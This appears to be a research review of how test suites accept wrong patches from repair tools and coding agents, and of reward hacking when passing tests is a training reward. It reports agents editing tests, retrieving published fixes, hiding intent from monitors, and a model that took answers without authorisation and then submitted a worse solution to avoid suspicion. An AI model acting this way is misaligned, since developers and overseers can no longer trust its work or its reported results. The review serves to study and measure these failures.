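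The median patch from each tool passed all the tests the tool was given but only 75% of the held-out tests, so at least half of the patches were wrong. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. This is a problem for ordinary maintenance, where a program usually works apart from the bug being fixed.

Smith and colleagues also measured the effect of coverage by running the tools with random samples of a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. Patches made with more tests clearly tended to do better on the held-out suite, but the number of tests explained little of the variation between patches.

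The origin of the tests made a larger difference. When the researchers swapped the suites, so that the tools used the KLEE tests and the instructor's tests judged the result, the patches did much worse. Yet the KLEE suite exercised every branch of the instructor's solution. One student's median function shows how such a suite can mislead a repair tool. The function worked unless the third number was the median and the first was the largest, as in 8, 2, 6. One of GenProg's patches dropped part of an earlier condition and added this rule:

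```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of the six KLEE tests had a second number smaller than the first. That test used 2, 0 and 1, and the patch passed because the third number was the median. But given 6, 2, 8, the patched function returns 8 instead of the median, 6. When all three numbers are different, the patched version fails for two of the six possible orders, one more than the student's version.

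In another run on the same function, GenProg made it return the third number whenever none of the earlier rules applied. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues present it as overfitting too, because they consider the function's checks for equal numbers to be mistaken, but those checks are harmless because if two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median. GenProg had found both a wrong patch and a correct one, and both passed the tests it was using.

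Held-out tests are also a proxy for correctness. The first median patch passes the whole KLEE suite, so it would have looked perfect if evaluated on that suite alone. Each assignment had only 6 to 10 KLEE tests, and the share of them that a patch passes may differ a lot from the share of real inputs it handles. Gaps in the held-out suite would make the tools look better than they are, so the finding that at least half of the patches were wrong is a lower bound.

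The students overfitted too. They could submit an assignment as often as they liked and learn how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but they never saw the tests. Many of their final versions failed held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools'.

But these were beginners, and professionals seem to do better. The 2012 GenProg paper cites a survey of 2,000 operating system fixes in which 14% to 24% were wrong. That is still a lot, but it is far below the 95% that Qi and colleagues found among GenProg's plausible patches, though the two studies covered different software and judged fixes differently.

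Smith and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not make them more general. Running several patches for the same bug and taking the most common answer helped a little at best, probably because the patches tended to make the same mistakes.

### Tools that reason symbolically

GenProg guesses an edit and then tests it. Tools based on symbolic reasoning instead use the tests to calculate what the edit must do. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied whether this prevents overfitting. They focused on Angelix, then one of the most advanced tools of this kind.

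Angelix picks a suspicious expression and treats its value as an unknown. It runs the program on a test, records how the output depends on the unknown, and solves for values that would make the test pass. It then builds a new expression that produces those values. Suppose x is 1 and y is 2 when the program reaches the expression, and the test passes only if the result is 1. Both `y - x` and `x` would work. If the expression was originally `x - y`, Angelix chooses `y - x` because it is closer to the original.

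The solver guarantees that the new expression gives the required result in that test. But when x is 5 and y is 9, `y - x` gives 4 and `x` gives 5, and the test doesn't show which is right. The preference for small changes is a sensible guess, but the original programmer may have made a bigger mistake. Angelix adds more tests to its calculation when a candidate fails them, but it can't use any information that isn't in the suite.

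Le and colleagues tested Angelix and several related tools on the student programs and on Codeflaws, a set of faulty programming contest entries. Contest entries also come with two test suites, one for the entrants and one for the organisers. The tools produced some good patches, but *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) puts the share of overfitting patches in this study at 73% to 81%. Le and colleagues suggest that one cause may be that the part of the tool that builds expressions returns the first solution it finds.

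### QuixBugs and the choice of bugs

By 2018, researchers were testing most new repair tools on the same few collections of bugs. Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) worried that progress on those collections might not carry over to other software. For *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, they used QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms, each with a fault on one line. The bugs came from a contest that gave programmers one minute to find and fix each fault.

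The final version of the QuixBugs study covers ten repair tools. The tools produced a total of 338 plausible patches for 16 of the 40 programs. The researchers judged 53.3% of these patches, or about 180, to be overfitting.

That is much lower than the 95% for GenProg, but it doesn't show that repair tools had become more reliable. The programs in QuixBugs are short, and each can be fixed by changing one line, which suits tools that make small edits. A few programs with many correct patches could also have lowered the overall figure considerably.

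The labels depend on the researchers' judgement. In the 2018 version, one author compared each patch with the reference program and discussed the verdict with another author. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some bias is unavoidable. They called a patch incorrect only if they could give an input on which its output differed from the reference program's. Before calling a patch correct, they had to be satisfied that it would match the reference program on every input, which is harder to check. A patch with a rarely triggered fault could therefore be labelled correct, so 53.3% is more likely to be too low than too high.

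*Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019) ran 11 tools on 2,141 bugs from five benchmarks and found that the tools did better on the heavily used Defects4J than on the others. It calls this "benchmark overfitting". This resembles overfitting to a test suite, except that here the tools' designers may have adapted to the benchmark. Even if every patch for Defects4J were labelled correctly, the results might overstate how well the tools would do on an unfamiliar program.

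### Counting correct patches separately

*Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* credits Qi and colleagues with introducing the idea of a plausible patch, which let researchers report both the number of bugs with a passing patch and the number with a correct one. According to Le Goues and colleagues' 2025 retrospective, researchers now usually compare patches by hand with the developers' fixes, and often also run held-out or automatically generated tests.

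The faulty test scripts took longer to fix. The GenProg project now asks researchers to use a newer dataset, ManyBugs, for future experiments, according to its publications page on the squaresLab website. But when Qi and colleagues submitted their paper in 2015, the libtiff scripts in ManyBugs still checked only the exit code.

Error rates can still be hard to compare because they may be shares of different things. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* gives overfitting rates of 92% to 98% for the three tools that Qi and colleagues re-examined. Those figures match the share of *bugs* for which each tool had no correct patch, including bugs for which it had no passing patch. As a share of passing patches, the error rates were 95% for GenProg, 91% for RSRepair and 89% for AE. The difference is small here, but it would be large for a tool that produced few patches, most of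 them correct.

Comparing patches with the developers' fix can also be too strict. Le Goues and colleagues point out in the retrospective that even experienced developers fix the same bug in different ways. Their example is a GenProg patch for openldap, a directory server that attackers could crash by sending requests with very large tag numbers. The patch removed a faulty loop that checked those numbers, which also stopped the server from accepting tags above 127. The developers' fix has no such limit, so a strict comparison would count the patch as wrong. But openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

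## How often do tests accept wrong patches from coding agents?

Researchers count a coding agent's patch as a fix if the project's tests pass, much as Le Goues and colleagues did with GenProg's patches in 2012. The agents are far more capable than GenProg, and most audits find that a much smaller share of their passing patches are wrong. But the estimates range from about 1% to more than 50%, depending on the tasks, whether the agent was trying to cheat, and what the auditor counts as wrong.

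### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The best-known tasks come from *SWE-bench*, which uses pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers can merge or turn down. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue, and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests on the code with and without the fix, and kept only tasks where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

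An agent receives the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, but doesn't see the tests. After it writes a patch, the grader runs the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the issue is resolved, and the pass-to-pass tests, which check for side effects. The patch has to pass all of them.

In 60% of the tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the issue is resolved. The median task has another 51 tests that check for side effects. The projects' developers wrote all these tests to check their own changes, not to grade other people's.

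Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious problem. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject a valid fix. The rating form had no matching question about tests that might accept a wrong fix, although developers could mention easily gamed tests in a free-text box. The screening was therefore much better suited to removing tests that reject valid fixes than tests that accept wrong ones.

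### Comparing patches with the reference fix

The grader also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature that other test files cover. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8% of them failed. One of the failing patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format, and the result didn't work with Django's existing decoding function.

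Wang and colleagues had a language model write new tests for the functions each patch affected, to look for faults that no existing test would catch. They kept a test if only the agent's patch or only the reference fix passed it. They found at least one such test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

In one example, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The human fix corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. GenProg had made the same kind of mistake when it deleted libtiff's overflow check.

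But a patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because an issue report may be only a few sentences long and often doesn't cover the case in which two patches differ. Extrapolating from the patches that were certainly wrong, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

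### Asking a model to find wrong patches

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested how many tasks would accept a wrong patch if a model went looking for one. The test used the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, except one whose reference fix failed in the test setup. The remaining 49 all come from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Rajan gave the attacking model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and told it to propose up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue.

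Rajan ran the proposed patches and compared each one that passed with the reference fix:

1. Compare the changed lines, ignoring spacing and comments. If they are the same, the patch is the reference fix and doesn't count.
2. For the other patches, have a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, write a script that calls the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. The model also labels each input according to whether the issue mentions that case.
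3. Run the script twice with the reference fix, and drop any input whose result changes between the two runs.
4. Run the script with the candidate patch. If any result differs from the reference fix's, the patch behaves differently.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a differing patch | Tasks where the difference shows on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
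| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The tests were the same for both models, so the increase from 22.4% to 57.8% comes entirely from the stronger attacker.

Some of the patches were obvious shortcuts that applied the fix only to the names or values in the tests or returned a fixed answer. Others were debatable. For example, one Django issue concerned what a function should return for an empty list of fields. A passing patch handled only an empty list, while the reference fix handles any empty collection. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches found clear shortcuts on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the table's stricter column is a useful check on the 57.8%.

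For the last row of the table, Sonnet 5.5 was not shown the reference fix. It was still told to write patches that didn't solve the issue, but 28 of the 91 patches that passed (31%) were the reference fix. When the model could see the fix it had to avoid, the share was 4%.

An auditor who counted every passing "exploit" as evidence of weak tests would include cases in which the tests correctly accepted a correct patch. Even Sonnet 4, which did see the reference fix, passed three tasks only by submitting it. Without the comparison, those tasks would have raised its rate from 22.4% to 28.6%.

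Rajan suggests that the model may have kept returning the real fix because a small fix can also be the shortest patch that passes, or because the model had memorised it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) supports memorisation for at least some tasks. When prompted with a fragment of the issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the reference fix for one of Rajan's 49 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the exact lines that the fix for another had removed.

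These attacks made cheating easier than it is in an ordinary SWE-bench run, where the agent sees neither the tests nor the fix. To test whether weak tests raise scores in practice, Rajan examined 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, agents passed the ones that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited about 29 percentage points more often than the others. Most of that gap arises because the comparison mainly separates tasks that models can pass from tasks that they can't. In the run used for the comparison, Sonnet 5.5 passed only 32 of the 49 tasks by any means, including all 28 that it exploited. After Rajan allowed for this and pooled three runs, there was still some evidence of a modest effect (p = 0.014).

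### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also checked patches from agents that had no instructions to cheat. SWE-smith is a public collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code, with the original code as the reference fix. Its developers released 5,016 records of agents attempting these tasks, which they had used to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept only records in which the agent's patch passed the tests, so the model learned from any wrong patches among them as if they were right.

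Rajan could extract the submitted patch from 3,973 of the records. Of these patches, 280 matched the reference fix and needed no further checking. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 projects and ran each alongside the reference fix, using the same kind of script as before. This gave usable results for 873 patches.

| Result | Patches | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
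| Behaves differently on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Running the code settled the first two rows. For the last row, Claude Opus 5.5 read the issue, both patches and the results for each of the 169 cases, and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless patches differed from the reference fix in things like the order or formatting of results, and 15 of them followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

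Some of the wrong fixes contained stored answers for the tested cases or made an exception for them. Others did damage, including one that removed two security checks from code that issues login tokens and another that made a library load only 400 of its 589 lexers, which split source code into meaningful parts.

Models made every final judgement. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first review had called wrong and called another 32 wrong, so the rate is 6.4% counting only the fixes both reviewers called wrong and 10.5% counting those either called wrong. A fresh copy of Opus 5.5 then reviewed 40 of the patches, chosen at random, and agreed with the first review on 90% of them.

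The reviewers all come from the same family of models and may miss the same errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The same family also wrote the scripts, which can miss faults, so even 19.4% is an upper limit only for the faults that the scripts could reveal. The 12 projects were also not a random sample. The 873 patches exclude those identical to the reference fix, so the share of wrong fixes among all accepted patches would be slightly lower.

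Two other training sets gave somewhat lower figures. In R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a case in the issue, and the reviewing model judged 5.4% to be wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, released by the chipmaker Nvidia, nine of 384 patches (2.3%) were judged wrong, though Rajan used a stricter review there and treats the result as a minimum. Two of those nine passed because the original pull request included unrelated work and the tests checked only that work, so a patch that ignored the issue could pass.

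### Why TestJack's rate is so much higher

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, audited 4,487 runs in which agents had passed tasks from five benchmarks. The agents used recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they were trying to do the tasks. The audit works like this:

1. A model lists the requirements in the task's instructions and checks which ones the benchmark's tests cover.
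2. It examines the agent's patch for requirements that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault.
3. It keeps a test only if the reference fix passes and the agent's patch fails.
4. A second model judges whether the instructions really require the tested behaviour. It doesn't use the reference fix to decide what the task requires.

Yao and colleagues call a run refuted if at least one test survives all four steps. They blame the instructions, and don't count the run as refuted, when a requirement is only implied and most of the models skip it. They refuted 1,545 runs, or 34.4%. In one of them, the tests the agent passed checked that a compressed file was small enough but never tried to decompress it. The agent had cut off the end of the file, which left it short enough to pass but invalid.

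| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the runs and 80% of the refutations. Without it, the rate would be 18.6%. DeepSWE's designers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that benchmarks inherit from pull requests. But its tasks involve long, original engineering work, and an agent with many requirements to meet has more chances to miss one that no test covers.

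For SWE-bench Verified, TestJack's 7.6% and Rajan's 57.8% measure different things. Rajan's figure is the share of *tasks* for which a model that could see the tests, and was trying to cheat, found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. TestJack's is the share of *passing runs* that were wrong when an agent, GPT-5.6, was trying to fix the issue. Even if a task is easy to cheat on, agents that are trying to fix the issue can write correct patches nearly every time. TestJack's figure is much closer to Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11%, which came from older agents and a different method. A reasonable estimate for ordinary use of SWE-bench Verified is that around one in ten passing patches is wrong.

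On DeepSWE, Rajan audited 1,344 passing patches from five of the leading models on the benchmark's leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, while TestJack's figure was 43.5%. Both audits used ordinary runs, so cheating instructions can't explain the gap. They used different versions of the benchmark and different sets of models, and Rajan left out tasks that were already fixed or excluded. But most of the gap seems to come from how each audit defined "wrong".

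In Rajan's intermediate counts, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference fix on a requirement that the instructions state, which is close to TestJack's rate. Two models then screened those 542 patches, and both classified 47 as wrong. A final, stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47 as wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. So both audits found differences in behaviour about equally often but counted different numbers of them as faults.

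The true rate is probably between the two. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound, and the filter was certainly strict, since a patch had to be called wrong three times to count. TestJack's method may be too strict where the instructions are vague. Yao and colleagues also tried reusing the tests written for one run on every other run of the same task. This refuted 64% of the passing DeepSWE runs, while the full audit had refuted only about half of them. They attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear instructions, and they list 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified. Having people who know the projects judge a sample of the disputed patches would help settle the question.

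### When tests reject correct patches

Rajan and TestJack examined only patches that had passed, so neither could find correct patches that the tests had rejected. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified instead examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the issue didn't describe. One SymPy pull request resolved three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the agent was told about only one.

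OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed even if all the others are sound. That is well above the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research group, and high for a benchmark that developers had already screened for this fault.

A model can pass tests like these through memory rather than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't ask for. The model's reasoning referred to Django having added a parameter of that name around that version.

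OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Five months later, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. After a closer review, agents supervised by a researcher classed 27.4% of the 731 as broken, and a separate team of engineers classed 34.1% as broken.

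This audit found some tests that were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the instructions, and others that covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers picked low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents picked it for 4.1%. They differed more on this category than on any other, which suggests that the agents were overlooking some weak tests.

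In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) have since repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Even so, Rajan found wrong patches that the tests accepted for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

The two kinds of error push a benchmark score in opposite directions, so an agent's score can be roughly right even when the tests misjudge many patches. But such a score is little help to a developer deciding whether to accept a particular patch.

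### What maintainers would merge

Project maintainers judge patches by broader criteria than any test suite covers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two studies of how human reviewers judge patches.

The first, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of these did not implement the main feature correctly, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that the passing patches needed 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken people. The result is preliminary, because it rests on only four passing patches and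 no maintainers took part in the review.

In the second, much larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

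The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. The gap appeared in all three projects.

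Maintainers rejected patches for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, but also for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's style. A patch with clumsy code can be correct in the sense used by Xiong and colleagues, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches were wrong. METR also tried counting a patch as acceptable if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being merged. The results were very similar, so small finishing touches alone don't explain the gap.

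The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, served as a check for false rejections. The maintainers found valid patches among them for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI's figure was much higher, at 59.4%, but OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a model kept failing. METR's sample is also small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards.

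## What happens when passing tests is the training reward?

Rewarding a coding model during training for each patch that passes the tests changes the model so that it writes more patches like those, whereas searching for a passing patch leaves the repair tool unchanged. If the tests accept wrong patches, or an agent can pass them without doing the repair, training may make the model better at passing the tests instead of at repairing software.

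### How a pass changes the model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error. One common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). With tests as the reward, it works like this:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task.
2. The training program runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's score.
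4. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely.
5. The adjusted model goes on to the next task.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If one of the passing attempts fixes the bug and the other hard-codes the expected output, both score about 1.7. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

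In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on Python exercises, scoring its programs in groups of eight. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the reward tests, every passing program failed a stronger set of tests.

A search doesn't change the share of correct candidates, p, or the checker's error rate, e, in the base-rate formula, but training can change both. Suppose a model writes a correct fix in 10% of its attempts, a wrong fix that passes in another 10%, and a failing patch in the rest. If training makes both kinds of pass five times as common, the pass rate rises from 20% to 100%, but half of the passes are still wrong. Correct fixes rise from 10% to 50% of attempts, which is a large improvement, though smaller than the pass rate suggests.

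Rewarding a model for passing tests has worse results if shortcuts are easier to learn than fixing bugs correctly. A correct fix usually depends on the details of one bug, while a shortcut such as finding the fix online can work for many bugs.

### Shortcuts in the Qwen Team's runs

*The Verification Horizon* reports how often this happened with Qwen-Turbo, one of Alibaba's models, on software tasks built from GitHub pull requests. The Qwen Team had already removed the most obvious leaks of the fix from these tasks. An automated review then labelled the suspicious behaviour in each run:

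| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Shaping the patch around the expected grading | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Changing tests or their expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
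| Changing the test setup | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Of the shortcuts, only the two kinds of outside lookup were associated with a higher pass rate. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its precautions had made the other shortcuts less rewarding. That may be right, but these pass rates come from different tasks. An agent stuck on a hard bug may be more likely to change the tests, and its run would probably have failed anyway. Published fixes may be easiest to find for popular projects that the model already knows well, so the 12-point advantage of runs that retrieved a solution doesn't measure how much retrieval helps.

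Some of the labelled behaviour may also be honest work. In the example of changing tests, an agent added a new file to Django's test folder to reproduce a bug and left the existing tests alone. In the example of searching the history, an agent ran `git log` to find an earlier pull request. Developers do both all the time, and the history search is a shortcut only if the history contains the fix.

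At this point, retrieved solutions accounted for only about 5% of all passes. The Qwen Team tracked a version of Qwen-Turbo through further training without any check on shortcuts, testing it on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. The team counted a pass as clean only if the run showed none of the shortcuts it looked for. The ordinary pass rate stayed high, and at times rose, while clean passes fell sharply late in training. In the final results, shortcuts accounted for 42% of this model's passes on average, and more than half on SWE-bench Verified.

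From the test results alone, the training run would have looked successful. The same thing can happen with other checkers. The Qwen Team found that models learned to pad a web page's code when they were trained on the verdicts of judges that read that code.

### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen Team's remedy is a monitor that checks how the agent passed the tests. It compares the log of each run, including its network connections, with a list of high-risk patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. A match lowers the reward for the suspect behaviour.

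A fixed list of shortcuts would soon go out of date, because a stronger model may find one nobody anticipated. So after each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new runs, giving priority to those that passed or set off the monitor. The team adds any recurring shortcut to the list before training continues.

These are the results with and without the monitor. Adding the clean and flagged passes gives the ordinary pass rate in the last column.

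| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

Passes that used flagged shortcuts almost disappeared, and clean passes rose by about 20 percentage points. The ordinary pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a developer comparing the two models by benchmark score would have picked the one that took shortcuts.

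### How clean is a clean pass?

The same monitor determined the penalty in training and which passes counted as clean afterwards. The clean pass rate is therefore a proxy that training optimises, like the test results it was supposed to correct. A model can lower its flagged rate by giving up shortcuts or by taking ones that the monitor doesn't detect.

There is evidence that models can hide what they are doing. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cite an earlier experiment in which coding agents learned to conceal their intent after being trained against a monitor that read their reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a case from Anthropic's testing of its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse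 solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

The Qwen Team's monitor is harder to evade in one respect because it has a record of actions. A download appears in the network log even if the agent leaves it out of its reasoning. But a fix the model remembers from earlier training leaves no such trace. OpenAI has shown that some models can recite reference fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and the monitor would count a pass obtained that way as clean.

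False alarms could inflate the improvement too. If the monitor flags a legitimate search of the project's history, the resulting pass doesn't count as clean. A model that learns to avoid such searches will have more clean passes, even if it was never cheating.

The figures also don't show that the monitored model was better at fixing bugs. About 62% of the unmonitored model's runs raised no flag, and about 65% of those passed. Nearly all of the monitored model's runs raised no flag, and about 61% of those passed. The increase in clean passes therefore came from having many more unflagged runs, each no more likely to pass. This comparison is a little unfair to the monitored model, because the unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mainly on the harder tasks. But it's equally possible that the unmonitored model could have fixed some of those bugs without looking up the answer.

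The drop in the ordinary pass rate is mildly encouraging, because the rate would probably have stayed near 69% if the monitored model had switched to equally effective hidden shortcuts. A stronger test would run both models with the shortcuts blocked. The Qwen Team disabled network access in a separate evaluation, where models had to write whole code repositories. People could also read a sample of the clean passes, or a second monitor that played no part in the training could check them.

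Even a perfect monitor would only show that the agent had worked honestly. An agent working honestly can still write a wrong patch that passes the tests, and about one in ten passing patches on SWE-bench Verified seem to be wrong.

### Training on ordinary weak tests

Rajan found wrong patches in public training data but makes no claim about how much such honest mistakes harm models when training rewards them. On that question, Rajan cites Zhang's experiment.

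Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and registered in advance the design and the criterion for a meaningful difference. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same 250 exercises. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, training for 400 steps each time, and used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

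The copy trained on the stronger tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.74, is well inside the registered margin of 1.5 points. The copy trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward on the training exercises, but those results were inflated, since its performance on the new exercises was about the same as the other copy's.

The weak tests did reward wrong programs. Of the programs that earned a reward, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these failing programs and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. So roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong, about half the share that failed the extra tests.

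The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. Wrong passes were about as common at the start as at the end, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On the exercise that produced the most persistent wrong passes, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single trick. Zhang also trained two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, for 800 steps and found no increase in wrong passes in any run. This result is fairly convincing for the DeepSeek model because its runs were precise enough. The Meta runs were less precise, and a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

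This is good evidence that weak tests don't always damage a model, but its scope is narrow. Both copies improved by less than 3 points on new exercises, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce. A loss of 0.75 points, which the experiment can't quite rule out, would be about a third of the gain.

The training method may also be insensitive to the quality of the reward. *Spurious Rewards* reports that GRPO raised a Qwen mathematics model's benchmark score by 21.4 points when the rewards were random and by 29.1 points when they depended on the right answer. The method can strengthen habits that a model already has, even when the reward carries no information. If something similar happened in Zhang's experiment, strong and weak tests would give similar results even if weak tests were not harmless in general. Zhang's main model comes from the same Qwen2.5 generation, but the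 difference between strong and weak tests also stayed within the margin for the DeepSeek and Meta models.

Other research suggests that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. According to Zhang, models tolerate up to 15% of random errors in the reward with little loss, because random errors average out over many attempts. But a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors of this kind to experiments with arithmetic problems. Some models stopped improving too early, and the performance of others collapsed.

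The Qwen Team got a more noticeable benefit from filtering out unclear or mismatched training tasks. The resulting model did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. But this filter also removed tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, so false acceptances can't fully explain the earlier results.

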